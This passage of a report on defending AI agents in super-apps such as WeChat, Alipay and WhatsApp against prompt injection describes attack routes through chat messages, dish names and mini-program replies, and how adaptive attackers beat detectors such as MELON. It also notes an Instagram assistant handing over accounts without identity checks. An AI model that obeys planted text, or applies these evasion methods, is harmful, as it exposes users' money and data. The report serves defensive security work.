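Strict separation is also less of a problem for many common super-app tasks, such as ordering food or booking a hotel, because they usually follow predictable steps. In the CaMeLoT test, no travel task was blocked by both systems, although 10 of the 20 failed under both for other reasons.

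Some tasks become possible if the agent can use other people's text only to choose from options that the user has set, as in the restaurant vote. An attacker might still change the result, but the agent would book one of the restaurants Lin had suggested.

For the landlord's deposit, the agent could show Lin the account number and amount and ask her to approve them, which would make them her own instructions. This protects her only if she checks them, and she may stop checking if the agent asks too often.

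The overnight requests are the hardest to handle. A model without tools could read all the messages and list what people want, and Lin could choose which requests the agent should carry out. But if the software then copied the chosen item into the planning model's input, untrusted text would be passed off as Lin's instruction, as happened with the notification agent. The software should instead turn Lin's choice into a standard task, such as "reply to Jun", and pass any details from Jun's message separately as untrusted values. Requests that don't fit a standard task would have to wait until Lin gives the instruction in her own words.

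The strictest design is most worthwhile for payments, messages to other people and the disclosure of private data, where a blocked request usually harms the user less than a successful attack. An agent can summarise a chat with fewer restrictions if it can't send anything while doing so, and filters that detect attacks can catch some of the remaining misleading text.

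## Confirming payments and other actions that are hard to undo

Permission rules can stop a stranger from choosing who gets Lin's money, but they can't verify whether she owes Li 180 yuan. Lin knows, so the agent has to ask her. If it asks about everything, she will soon tap "yes" without reading, so developers should require confirmation mainly for actions that she can't easily reverse.

### Which actions need approval

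| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a person | Rarely without the recipient's help | Approval every time, plus a daily limit |
| Purchase | Sometimes, through a refund | Approval every time, or a limit for small purchases from a familiar shop |
| Message | Not once someone has read it | Approval of the recipient and text, plus a limit on recipients |
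| Public post | She can delete it, but others may have copied it | Approval every time |
| Private data sent to a mini-program | No | Approval for each new recipient and type of data |
| Password, linked phone number or the agent's permissions | Sometimes, but an attacker may lock her out first | Approval every time, with fresh proof of identity |
| Ordinary setting, such as text size | Yes | A notice with an undo button |
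| Draft, reminder or shopping basket | Yes | None |

Some actions are easy to reverse but help an attacker do something that is hard to reverse. Lin can unmute her notifications in seconds, but an attacker might mute them to hide the alert for a later payment. Muting payment alerts should therefore need approval, even though it looks like an ordinary setting.

A short delay can also make an action reversible. If the agent waits a minute before sending a message and shows a cancel button, Lin has a chance to cancel the message. This doesn't help when she is asleep, so an agent that works overnight should leave such messages for her to approve in the morning.

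### WeChat's order and payment sequence

Tencent's documentation for developers shows how a user orders a latte through a mini-program:

1. The user asks for a latte with less sugar. The model on WeChat's servers loads the shop's SKILL and calls a function named confirmOrder.
2. The function runs on her phone, identifies her through her WeChat login and has the shop's server create an order.
3. The order details go back to the model, which tells the phone to display them on a card.
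4. She taps "confirm payment" on the card, and the tap returns to the model as a message.
5. The model calls a second function, payOrder, which gets the payment details from the shop's server.
6. WeChat Pay's own payment screen opens, and she pays.
7. The phone checks with the shop's server that the payment went through, and the model has it display the result.

Only the second of the user's two apparent confirmations, the payment screen, is a check outside the model. The first, her tap on the card, is a message for the model to interpret, and nothing in Tencent's diagram would stop a misled model from calling payOrder without that tap. Tencent's July restriction changed the fifth and sixth steps by requiring the payment request to come from a card or page on her screen. This makes the process safer, but WeChat Pay's screen is still the most important check, because the agent can't complete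 the payment alone as long as that screen requires her password or fingerprint.

Before paying, the user needs to see the payee, the amount, the item and any delivery address. These details may be on different screens. The card shows the order the shop created first, while the payment screen uses details the shop's server supplies later. The diagram includes no step that compares the two. A dishonest shop could put 18 yuan on the card and request 180, and the user would have to notice the difference herself.

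Payment screens usually show the payee and the amount but not the delivery address. On a delivery platform, the payee may be the platform rather than the restaurant. In the noodle order, everything on the payment screen could be correct while the food went to the attacker. WeChat could fix this by showing the item, payee, amount and address together on a screen drawn by its own code, and refusing the payment if any of them changed afterwards.

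### Why people approve bad requests

Even a complete and accurate confirmation screen protects the user only if she reads it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't measure how many harmful ones users would approve, but it does show that they rarely have reason to refuse. If Lin's agent places 300 orders a year and one of them is hostile, she will be right to approve the other 299, and she may get used to approving orders without reading the screen.

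Older research on browser and phone warnings gives a better idea of how often people ignore them. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. For malware and phishing warnings, the figures were about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. In a 2012 Android study by Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it.

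The browser results suggest that people don't ignore every warning and that design may make a large difference. But those warnings signaled a problem, while a payment confirmation looks the same for a good order and a bad one. I expect people to miss bad orders more often than they ignore phishing warnings, though a payment does remind them that money is at stake.

An agent can also describe an action falsely. It might tell Lin that it is confirming her usual order when the payment is for something else. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini similarly hid the real question from the user. Code should therefore generate the approval text from the values it is about to submit and show the agent's own explanation separately, if at all.

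An accurate description still won't reveal that an attacker influenced the choice of shop. If the agent believes the fake review claiming that the other noodle shops have closed, the approval screen shows a real restaurant, a normal price and Lin's address, so she has no reason to refuse. If the screen also marked the shop as new to her and showed the alternatives that the agent rejected, she could still be fooled, but she would have a chance to notice that her favourite shop was missing.

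### WeChat Pay's card for agents

Since people will approve some bad payments, it makes sense to limit how much each mistake can cost. On 17 June 2026, WeChat Pay launched a card for AI agents, which is really a separate balance inside the user's WeChat wallet. 财经网's *微信支付发布AI专属卡 WorkBuddy率先接入* (2026) describes three protections:

- The agent can spend only the card's balance and doesn't receive the password to the main account.
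- The user decides how much money to put on the card and can take it back at any time.
- She has to confirm every order on her phone.

WeChat's announcement, carried in DoNews' *微信支付AI专属卡发布* (2026), promised that the AI couldn't spend a cent without the user's final approval.

The card worked first with WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent for desktop computers. In Caixin Global's *Tencent lets AI agent make purchases through WeChat Pay* (2026), a user asks WorkBuddy on her computer for nearby restaurant deals. The agent recommends some, starts a payment from the card and waits for her to confirm it on her phone. Using two devices improves security because an agent taken over by a hostile file on her computer can send a bad order to her phone, but can't tap the button there or change what WeChat Pay displays.

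In September, Tencent extended the card to two more agent platforms, OpenClaw and DeepSeek Harness. According to TechNode's *WeChat Pay expands AI AgentPay Card to DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw* (2026), the card could pay for more than 700 skills on SkillHub, Tencent's market for agent skills, and users still had to confirm each payment by phone. The card's separate balance is particularly useful for an agent like OpenClaw, because Tencent can't control what else the agent reads or which other tools it has.

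However, *The Five Layers of Constraint on WeChat's Xiaowei* pointed out that the card didn't work with Xiaowei at launch. Anyone assessing Xiaowei should therefore check which account its orders draw on, rather than assume that the card's balance limits the loss.

### Alipay's agent payments and compensation

Alipay, WeChat Pay's main Chinese rival, lets agents pay from the user's ordinary account. How much she has to approve depends on the product:

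| Alipay product | What the user approves | What the agent can do without asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Abao, the assistant in the Alipay app | Each payment | Choose items and fill in the order |
| AI Wallet | Each payment, or a limit for small ones | Make small payments within the limit |
| Delegated purchase on Taobao | One future purchase, after an identity check | Buy when the price meets her conditions |

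In *AI版支付宝来了，巨头们为何争相抢占超级入口* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a reporter asked Abao for a McDonald's chicken burger. Abao opened the mini-program, picked a nearby restaurant, filled the basket and stopped for the reporter to confirm the payment. Xiaowei works in a similar way.

The AI Wallet's automatic payments are a bigger departure. In *China's Alipay Launches World's First Personal AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping*, an Alipay official told Chen in late May 2026 that users could approve each payment or set a limit for automatic ones. By then, Alipay's AI Pay had processed 300 million agent payments, up from 120 million in February. In *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*, Alipay's international arm, Alipay+, advertises the convenience of payments with no "manual confirmation for every small transaction".

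The Taobao feature gets the user's approval in advance. The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao* gives the example of a user who asks for leggings at a target price and proves her identity. The AI then monitors prices and places the order. The authorisation covers only one purchase, which limits the damage. But she approves a price before she knows which seller the agent will choose, so someone who lists counterfeit leggings just below her target might get the order.

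In September, Alipay announced a second agent to check the shopping agent's work. Before paying, it compares the order with the user's original request and budget. 智东西's *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* (2026) adds that Alipay's system will pay if the order fits the user's authorisation, ask the user if it is in doubt, and refuse if the order clearly exceeds the authorisation. This could catch a changed address or an inflated price. But both agents could fail together if they read the same hostile text, so fixed rules should still enforce the limits. Ant Group's Li Jiajia acknowledged to Yicai and other outlets that privacy boundaries keep payment companies from fully knowing what users intend.

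Alipay's approach also includes compensation. The Five Layers article reports that Abao relies on manual confirmation and on Alipay's promise "you dare to pay, I dare to compensate". That promise is much older than Alipay's agents. 环球网 (2019) reported that it covered stolen accounts in full and that Alipay made 80% of payouts within a day. In some doubtful cases, Alipay paid if the user supplied basic evidence, such as a receipt for a police report.

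But an agent that obeys a hostile message differs from a stolen account, because the user logged in herself and may have confirmed the payment. IT时报's *AI开始“摸钱包”了* (2026) reports that Alipay's user agreement treats actions taken with AI assistance as the user's own, at her own risk. It also mentions a person who lost 1,618 yuan to a fraud after an AI model brought up the wrong payment code. It is unclear whether Alipay's promise or its user agreement would prevail if an agent were hijacked, so I wouldn't count on compensation as a safeguard.

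WeChat Pay users may have a similar gap. 众安在线's *个人微信支付账户资金被盗损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026) insures against theft through stolen passwords or security tools, accounts opened with stolen identity documents, and swapped payment codes. None of these clearly describes an order that an attacker altered and the user then confirmed.

Lu Lei, a deputy governor of China's central bank, said that current rules for resolving disputes assume a person makes the final decision, according to Xinhua's *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线* (2026). In a convention issued under the central bank's guidance, the payment industry's association asked its members to define what an agent may do, sign agreements with users that make responsibilities clear, and use transaction limits.

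### A balance cap or approval for each purchase

Suppose Lin has 4,000 yuan in her main account and considers putting 300 yuan on a separate card for her agent. An attacker hijacks the agent and tries once to take as much as possible. The table compares her average loss if she mistakenly approves 5% of bad payments with her average loss if habit has raised that share to 30%.

| Arrangement | Largest loss | Average loss at 5% | Average loss at 30% |
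|---|---|---|---|
| Main account, approval for each purchase | 4,000 yuan | 200 yuan | 1,200 yuan |
| Card with 300 yuan, no approval | 300 yuan | 300 yuan | 300 yuan |
| Card with 300 yuan, approval for each purchase | 300 yuan | 15 yuan | 90 yuan |

If Lin is careful, approval alone gives a slightly lower average loss than the cap alone, but she could still lose everything in the account. Once she approves by habit, the cap is much better. Using both is best in every column, which supports WeChat Pay's design.

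Repeated attempts weaken approval further. If Lin has a 5% chance of missing each bad payment and the attacker tries ten times, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. The cap still limits her losses, unless she refills the card without checking where the money went. An automatic top-up would remove most of that protection.

The cap's main drawback is that 300 yuan is too little for a plane ticket. Lin could transfer the ticket price to the card just before buying and withdraw anything left over. For regular small purchases, such as a daily coffee, a low cap without approval might be reasonable, because it lets her focus on approving the larger ones.

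### Signed payment instructions

Shops and payment companies also need to know what the user approved. Google introduced AP2, an open standard for agent payments, in 2025 to give them proof in the form of digital signatures. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

1. The shop signs a record of the order and sends it to the shopping agent.
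2. The agent prepares two approvals, called mandates. One tells the shop what the user is buying, and the other authorises the payment. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. A "trusted surface", an approval screen that isn't allowed to use a language model, shows the user the purchase and gets her signature.
4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for the purchase.
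5. The shop checks the other mandate against the order it created, and then takes the payment.

If a hijacked agent changes the dish or the price after the user signs, the hash no longer matches and the shop has to reject the order. All these checks run in ordinary code, so persuasive text can't bypass them.

AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, and the agent signs the final order with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check that the order fits those limits. The specification recommends that the user's authorisation expire as soon as the task allows, and forbids the agent from reusing it unless the previous attempt was rejected. Since an attacker may control the agent, the payment company should also enforce this restriction on reuse.

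In a dispute, the mandates and signed receipts show which order the user approved and what each company received. These records would help Lin if a shop charged more than she had agreed to, or if her agent exceeded a limit she had signed. The signatures can't show that she read the screen, that the seller was honest or that the agent chose the seller without outside influence.

In the noodle order, every signature could be valid, because the attacker's address was already in the order when Lin approved it. The record might even be used against her, since it would prove that she signed an order with that address. Before relying on such records, a payment company should decide who bears the loss when a user approves an order that an attacker partly wrote.

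## Screening messages, reviewing mini-programs and removing accounts

A payment confirmation protects one user at a time. If Lin notices a strange address and cancels her order, the attacker moves on to people who don't know what she saw. Tencent, unlike Lin, the restaurant or outside security companies, can recognise the same attack in many chats, slow its spread, withdraw a mini-program from every phone and close the accounts behind it. But it first has to tell attacks from ordinary use, and with more than a billion accounts, even a tiny error rate affects many innocent people.

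### How injection detectors work

Most detectors are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The detector gives each message or mini-program reply a score between 0 and 1 before the agent reads it. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software keeps the text from the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

A platform can also use a larger model to check whether a piece of text is meant to make the agent do something its user didn't request. This takes much more computing power. A method called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent tries to send the same email both times, the instruction to send it probably came from the text the agent read.

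Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors on three sets of attacks. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel and banking. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu hid the τ-bench attacks in product names, as a seller could do on a shopping mini-program. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions. On each set, Liu measured each detector's detection rate at the threshold where it falsely flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

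| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard appears excellent on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA texts, though not the attacks in Liu's test. The data also included most of the τ-bench attacks, but as short prompts, and PIGuard detected those attacks no more often than ones it wasn't trained on. Detectors seem to work best on text in the same form as their training examples. Tencent would therefore need to train and test one on real mini-program replies and Chinese chats, neither of which Liu's study included.

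### Attackers who adapt

Liu's attacks were fixed, so the detection rates are probably higher than a platform would get against someone who rewrites an attack after each failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who do this. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Their automated attack on detectors worked like this:

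1. A language model writes several versions of a hostile text.
2. The researchers put each version into something the agent reads, such as a calendar entry.
3. Another model rates how close the agent came to obeying. The attacker also gets the detector's score.
4. The first model improves the most promising versions and tries again, up to 800 times.

These are the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

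| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Google's Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |

The detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded in 71% of the scenarios. PIGuard also almost halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Many of the successful attack texts looked like dull office notes about a required procedural step. A detector can't block all such notes without also blocking real ones.

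MELON did no better against the adaptive attack, which succeeded in 76% of scenarios against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, and in 95% once the attacker knew how the defence worked. The attacker could add a line telling any system making a summary to ignore the instruction, so MELON's second run looked innocent. In a contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants together beat every defence they faced.

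The models in that study are now old, and newer detectors may hold up better. *WARD* (2026) describes a detector for web agents, trained against an attacker that kept adapting to it. The detector reduced attack success to 0% on one benchmark. This is encouraging, but most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also reported rates near zero, so independent researchers should try to break this one.

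Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they are cheap to run and stop unsophisticated attacks. Detectors can also force an attacker to make more attempts. The median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 attempts without a detector and 46 with the detector PIGuard. A criminal practising on Xiaowei would have to make these attempts through WeChat, where Tencent could notice an account that set off the detector dozens of times in an afternoon. Tencent should also keep the detector's score secret, since an attacker could use it to see which changes are helping.

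### False alarms among a billion messages

If a platform screens one billion harmless messages a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it gets one million false alarms a day. An error rate of 0.1% is realistic for a good detector, as the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged that share of ordinary text in Liu's study.

If 10,000 of the billion messages are attacks and the detector catches 70%, it flags 7,000 of them, but only about one in 144 flagged messages is an attack. Checking every flag for 30 seconds would take more than 1,000 people working full time, and in a morning most of them would see only a handful of real attacks among hundreds of harmless messages.

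The platform can reduce this work by screening only what an agent is about to read. If agents read 2% of the messages, the false alarms fall to 20,000 a day. Most flagged messages also don't need a human check if flagging has mild consequences. WeChat could deliver Mei's message to Lin as usual but leave it out of Xiaowei's input and tell Lin it did. A false alarm would then make a summary slightly worse, whereas deleting the message might make Lin miss her friend's dinner.

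A detector that rarely flags ordinary text by mistake may still flag much of the harmless text that agents read. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of harmless replies in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a reply that only confirmed a password change. One flagged reply can also stop a whole task, so ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks. A platform should count the tasks a detector blocks as well as the messages it flags.

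### Recognising one attack in many accounts

A detector normally gives identical text the same score every time, so if the same message is sent to 100,000 chats, the detector misses every copy or none. To have more than one chance of catching the message, the platform needs evidence that differs between recipients.

Some recipients will report the message. If one in 1,000 does, the first 10,000 deliveries will produce ten reports. If 1% of the agents obey the message and try to send private data to a stranger, permission checks will also block about 100 attempts, all soon after the agents read the same text. Tencent could use the reports and blocked attempts to identify the message and withhold it from the other 90,000 agents, even though its detector had let it through.

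Removing reported accounts helps only if the attack doesn't reach everyone at once. Tencent could make agents wait ten minutes before reading messages from new accounts, which would give reports time to arrive and only slightly inconvenience most users. It could also limit how many agents one account can reach in an hour.

An attacker can have a language model reword every copy of a malicious message, so matching the text isn't enough. The destination of the money or data is harder to vary. If hundreds of agents suddenly try to send orders to the same unfamiliar address, Tencent can block that address however the messages are worded.

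### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Tencent can do all this on its servers because WeChat lacks end-to-end encryption. Citizen Lab described a system that automatically censors messages by keyword for accounts from mainland China. The system also checks images against a blacklist and reads the text inside them. Tencent therefore already has much of the machinery for finding hostile text, but access to every message also lets a company censor its users.

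Meta can't normally read personal chats on WhatsApp, which makes it harder to offer AI features because large models usually have to run on a server. Meta's Private Processing system runs models on servers whose hardware is designed to keep even Meta from reading the messages. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that any attempt to weaken this protection will either stop the system or become publicly discoverable.

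Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, explain how it summarises unread messages:

1. The user taps a button to request the summary. Meta can't start the process for her.
2. Her phone gets a token that lets it use the service without revealing who she is.
3. The phone encrypts the messages and sends them through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so that Meta can't link the request to her.
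4. Before releasing the messages, the phone checks cryptographic evidence that the server is running approved software.
5. Inside the protected servers, one model writes the summary and a second, called Output Guard, checks whether it meets Meta's standards.
6. The summary returns to her phone, and the servers keep neither the messages nor the summary.

Meta hired the security company NCC Group to examine the system. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group reported 21 problems, and Meta fixed 16 of them. One of the worst would have let Meta break its own privacy promises by sending malicious encryption settings to phones.

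A second security company, Trail of Bits, found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the server loaded some settings after creating the fingerprint that phones use to check its software. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to load code that recorded every message, and phones would still have accepted the server. Meta fixed this before launch. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four and left eight minor ones unresolved.

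The audits make Meta's privacy promise much more credible, but users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious code in the parts it hasn't published. They also have to trust it not to collude with Fastly or with Cloudflare, which keeps the public log of approved software.

Private Processing prevents Meta from reading messages, but an attacker can still send a message written to distort the model's summary. Meta could run an injection detector inside the protected servers, perhaps alongside Output Guard. That would protect individual users, but the service stores nothing and handles requests anonymously, so it couldn't detect that 10,000 people had received the same attack.

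### What Meta can still detect

When a user reports a chat, WhatsApp receives recent messages from it. These messages can reveal the wording of an attack, but only if the user notices something wrong. She may never see an instruction hidden in a contact card, so the app should also let her report what her agent did.

Encryption leaves metadata visible, such as when an account was created and how many people it contacts. This is often enough to find accounts that send spam, and WhatsApp has disabled millions of scam-linked accounts before criminals could use them. Metadata is less useful for detecting a hijacked account that sends one message to each of a few dozen friends.

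A third option is to run a detector on the phone, where the messages are already readable. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 has about 71 million parameters, so it should fit easily on a modern phone. It caught about 61% of the attacks in both of Liu's agent tests and flagged none of the harmless replies at its default threshold. The phone could withhold a suspicious message from the agent without revealing the message's contents to Meta.

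The drawback of running the detector on phones is that criminals could copy it from the app and test thousands of wordings against it in private, with access to its exact scores. Meta would see nothing until they sent the finished attack. The detector should therefore be updated often, and the limits on what the agent can do have to hold even if the detector fails.

### Russia's MAX and the risk of a platform with too much access

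The case for screening depends on the platform acting in users' interests. Priyanka and colleagues examined what could happen if it doesn't by studying MAX, a state-backed Russian super-app that the technology company VK launched in 2025. Russians increasingly need it for school chats, payments and public services.

The researchers tested 90 mini-programs while recording what passed through MAX. Screen capture from inside the app worked in 31 of 35 attempts and could show a login form while someone was still filling it in. The app also controls the login tokens that mini-programs rely on, so it could impersonate a user to a bank or school without the user's knowledge.

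The study shows that MAX could take such screenshots if its owner chose to or the government forced it to, but found no evidence that the app does so in normal use. People have reason to worry about this in Russia, where journalists found that VK was involved in nearly 46% of criminal cases over social media posts during a 14-year period.

An AI agent would make this access more useful to a hostile platform. Someone spying on millions of people has to find the interesting chats, and an agent that already summarises chats could find them. The platform could also invent a message or an approval and record it as the user's own. The origin labels that protect Lin from strangers can't protect her from the platform, because the platform writes them.

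Priyanka and colleagues want phone makers to let users cut off a super-app's network access and background activity, and eventually to make its dealings with mini-programs open to inspection. A platform could also reduce how much users need to trust it by running detectors on the phone, storing only flagged text and deleting it soon after, and letting outside auditors check that it doesn't use security filters for political searches.

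### A security review for mini-programs

Screening mini-programs raises fewer privacy problems because developers submit their software for the public to use. A review for mini-programs that agents may call should cover at least four things:

| What to check | Questions for the reviewer | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Who owns the business? Has WeChat removed their other mini-programs? | When the owner or the account receiving payments changes |
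| Code | Which servers does it contact, and what data does it request? | With every new version |
| Instructions | Does each one concern the developer's own service? Does the service need every input? | With every change of wording |
| Replies | Do they tell the agent to do anything unrelated? Can customers add text to them? | Regularly, because they can change without a new version |

A dishonest developer will provide clean sample replies, so WeChat should also collect replies itself, from test accounts that look like ordinary customers. If a server sends hostile text to 1% of users at random, 20 checks have an 18% chance of finding it, and 300 have a 95% chance. More checks won't help if the developer can recognise the test accounts, so WeChat should also look for unusual changes in the replies that real users' agents receive, such as a shop name that grows from 20 characters to 300.

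The reviewer should then test the mini-program as an attacker would. In a test copy of a restaurant's mini-program, for example, she can put an instruction in a dish name and see whether the agent follows it. In June, Tencent added a tool that records how the agent handles a test conversation and lets the developer replay it. A reviewer could use such recordings to compare the agent's actions with and without the hostile dish name.

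### What WeChat's scoring measures

The minimum scores that TMTPost reported measure quality, not security, and so does the official self-test. CloudBase's *Connect to wxa-skill-eval Evaluation* explains that the tool simulates conversations with users and assesses four things:

- whether the SKILL understands the request
- whether it takes sensible steps
- whether the final answer is good
- how many of its functions and cards the test covers

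A malicious SKILL could score well on all of these. For example, the booking function that collects a summary of Lin's recent chats would still interpret her request correctly, book the right table and give a correct answer. The stolen chats might even improve its score by helping it predict what she likes.

CloudBase recommends at least 30 test cases for each SKILL and says that the results don't count towards WeChat's official review. Security should be a separate pass-or-fail test in that review, so that fast service can't make up for a function that leaks data.

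Regulation may push WeChat in this direction. According to TMTPost, which cites trade media, China has begun work on a mandatory security standard for agents. It would require clear authorisation and records that let investigators trace what an agent did.

When a mini-program fails a later check, WeChat can first block agents from calling it but still let people open it. This immediately removes the main danger to agents and lets an honest restaurant keep some of its business while WeChat investigates. If the developer turns out to be malicious, WeChat should remove the mini-program and look for others with the same owner, servers or payment account.

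### Action against unauthorised AI tools

WeChat also acts against agents that other people connect without permission. In April 2025, it cracked down on outside tools that read chat records, warning that they could lead to privacy breaches, misuse of data and fraud. Media coverage collected by the OECD mentions apps that used the records to build an AI double of the user.

HuixiangDou is an open-source assistant that answers questions in group chats. In January 2024, its guide *集成 wechaty 魔改版个人微信(不推荐)* warned that every unofficial method of connecting to WeChat carried a risk of account bans. The methods it listed included modifying the app while it runs, simulating taps and reading text from the screen.

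ClawBot works only in one-to-one chats, so people who want OpenClaw in a group still have a reason to use unofficial tools. Bans alone are unlikely to stop them. A limited official connection for groups, with permissions that Tencent could enforce, might be safer.

Finding unauthorised tools is also difficult. An agent that operates WeChat through a phone's accessibility permissions can look much like a blind person's screen reader. Blocking everything that uses these permissions would stop many agents, but would also lock out people who can't use WeChat any other way.

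### Closing accounts and hearing appeals

There appears to be no public data on how often WeChat closes the wrong account, so outsiders can't judge how well its enforcement works. Even a low error rate would affect many people. If a platform closes five million accounts in a year and 1% of those closures are mistakes, 50,000 people wrongly lose their accounts.

The loss can be severe because a super-app account is also a wallet and a way to reach public services. Priyanka and colleagues describe closing one as a form of "partial expulsion from society", and point to the effects when Tencent blocked WeChat accounts in 2022. The response should therefore depend on what the evidence shows:

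| Evidence | Suitable first response |
|---|---|
| The user's agent obeyed a hostile message | Pause the agent and leave the rest of the account alone |
| An established account suddenly sends attack text to its contacts | Stop it from sending messages until the owner proves her identity |
| A new account sends attack text to hundreds of strangers | Suspend the account |
| A user connects an unauthorised AI tool | Disconnect the tool and warn her, then suspend the account if she reconnects it |

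If someone has hijacked Mei's account, closing it punishes the victim. She needs her account back, and her friends need to know which messages to ignore. Even users whose accounts stay closed should be able to withdraw their money and save their contacts.

An appeal should go to a person who didn't make the original decision. Tencent should tell the user which rule she allegedly broke and show her the messages or actions that count against her, unless this would expose another victim. It can keep the detector's score and threshold secret. It should also publish how many appeals succeed, though this number would understate its mistakes because many people never appeal.

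AI can help sort appeals, but it shouldn't have the power to restore accounts. An attacker may have written the appeal, and Meta's Instagram assistant has already handed over accounts without a proper identity check.

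## Testing before release and responding to incidents

Meta could have caught the flaw in its Instagram assistant with one test that asked it to send a reset link to an address that didn't belong to the account. Most weaknesses in an agent are harder to find, because the same attack can fail hundreds of times before it succeeds. So the company needs a large test before release and a plan for the attacks that the test misses.

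### The test plan

Testers can use the inventory to decide what to try. Xiaowei's inventory has nine sources of text and nine kinds of action, which makes 81 pairs, such as a Moments post that starts a call or a dish name that sends a message. Trying each pair 1,000 times takes 81,000 attempts. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, 50 test phones can finish in about 14 hours, so testers have little reason to skip a pair.

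The attempts should differ in more than their wording:

| What to vary | What to try |
|---|---|
| Route | Private messages, contact cards, group messages from impostors, mini-program replies, dish names, reviews |
| Number of attempts | One, ten and several hundred, with a rewrite after each failure |
| Attacker's knowledge | None, then full knowledge of the detector and the permission rules |
| Language | Mandarin, Cantonese, English, smaller languages, and a language the user doesn't speak |
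| Voice and images | Voice messages, a loudspeaker near the phone during a spoken request, text in photos |
| Time | Text that the agent reads today but that takes effect in a later session |

Testers should repeat the plan for every model that might handle a request. 财经网 reported in June that Xiaowei runs mainly on WeChat's own model, WeLM, but passes some requests to DeepSeek. One DeepSeek model did poorly in PromptArmor's November test, though it isn't clear which DeepSeek model Xiaowei uses. WeLM can take in 90,000 to 100,000 Chinese characters at once, so testers should try hiding an instruction deep in a long file.

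A shared checklist would let outsiders compare products. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with 55 measures, combining static checks, tests of the running agent and simulated attacks. It is only a draft, but all four researchers work for China Mobile, which is helping to write China's mandatory standard for agents.

### What counts as a successful attack

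Testers should define success before they start, or they may be tempted to explain away awkward results. In one possible test, Lin asks the agent to summarize a chat, and a message in the chat tells the agent to send her payment records to a stranger.

| What the agent does | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | Failed attack |
| Looks up her payments but sends nothing | Unauthorised step |
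| Tries to send them, but code blocks the message | Hijacked model, but no harm |
| Asks Lin to approve the message | Success, unless a separate study shows that users notice |
| Sends them | Success |
| Repeats the attacker's false claim in the summary | Success, if the attacker wanted to mislead her |

The company should report how often attacks redirect the model as well as how often they cause harm. If attacks redirect the model in 20% of attempts but never cause harm, the product depends entirely on its other safeguards, and one bug in the permission code could expose every user.

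An agent that refuses everything would pass all these tests, so testers also need to measure lost usefulness. They can run the same harmless tasks with the safeguards on and off, and count completed tasks, wrong refusals and extra requests for approval. Some tasks should contain instructions that the user wants followed, such as Mei's advice to get the large noodles. To have a good chance of detecting a small loss, such as a fall in completed tasks from 90% to 87%, testers need about 1,800 tasks in each setting, or fewer if they use the same tasks in both.

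### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 0.3%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

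A rate of 0.3% sounds low, but if agents read hostile messages 3 million times, it allows up to 9,000 hijacks.

| Attempts without a success | Highest likely success rate | Hijacks in 3 million readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 89,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 900 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 30 |

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. A tester might reach 1,000 attempts by running 20 wordings 50 times each. If each wording either always works or never does, those attempts amount to only 20 independent tests, and up to 14% of similar wordings could work.

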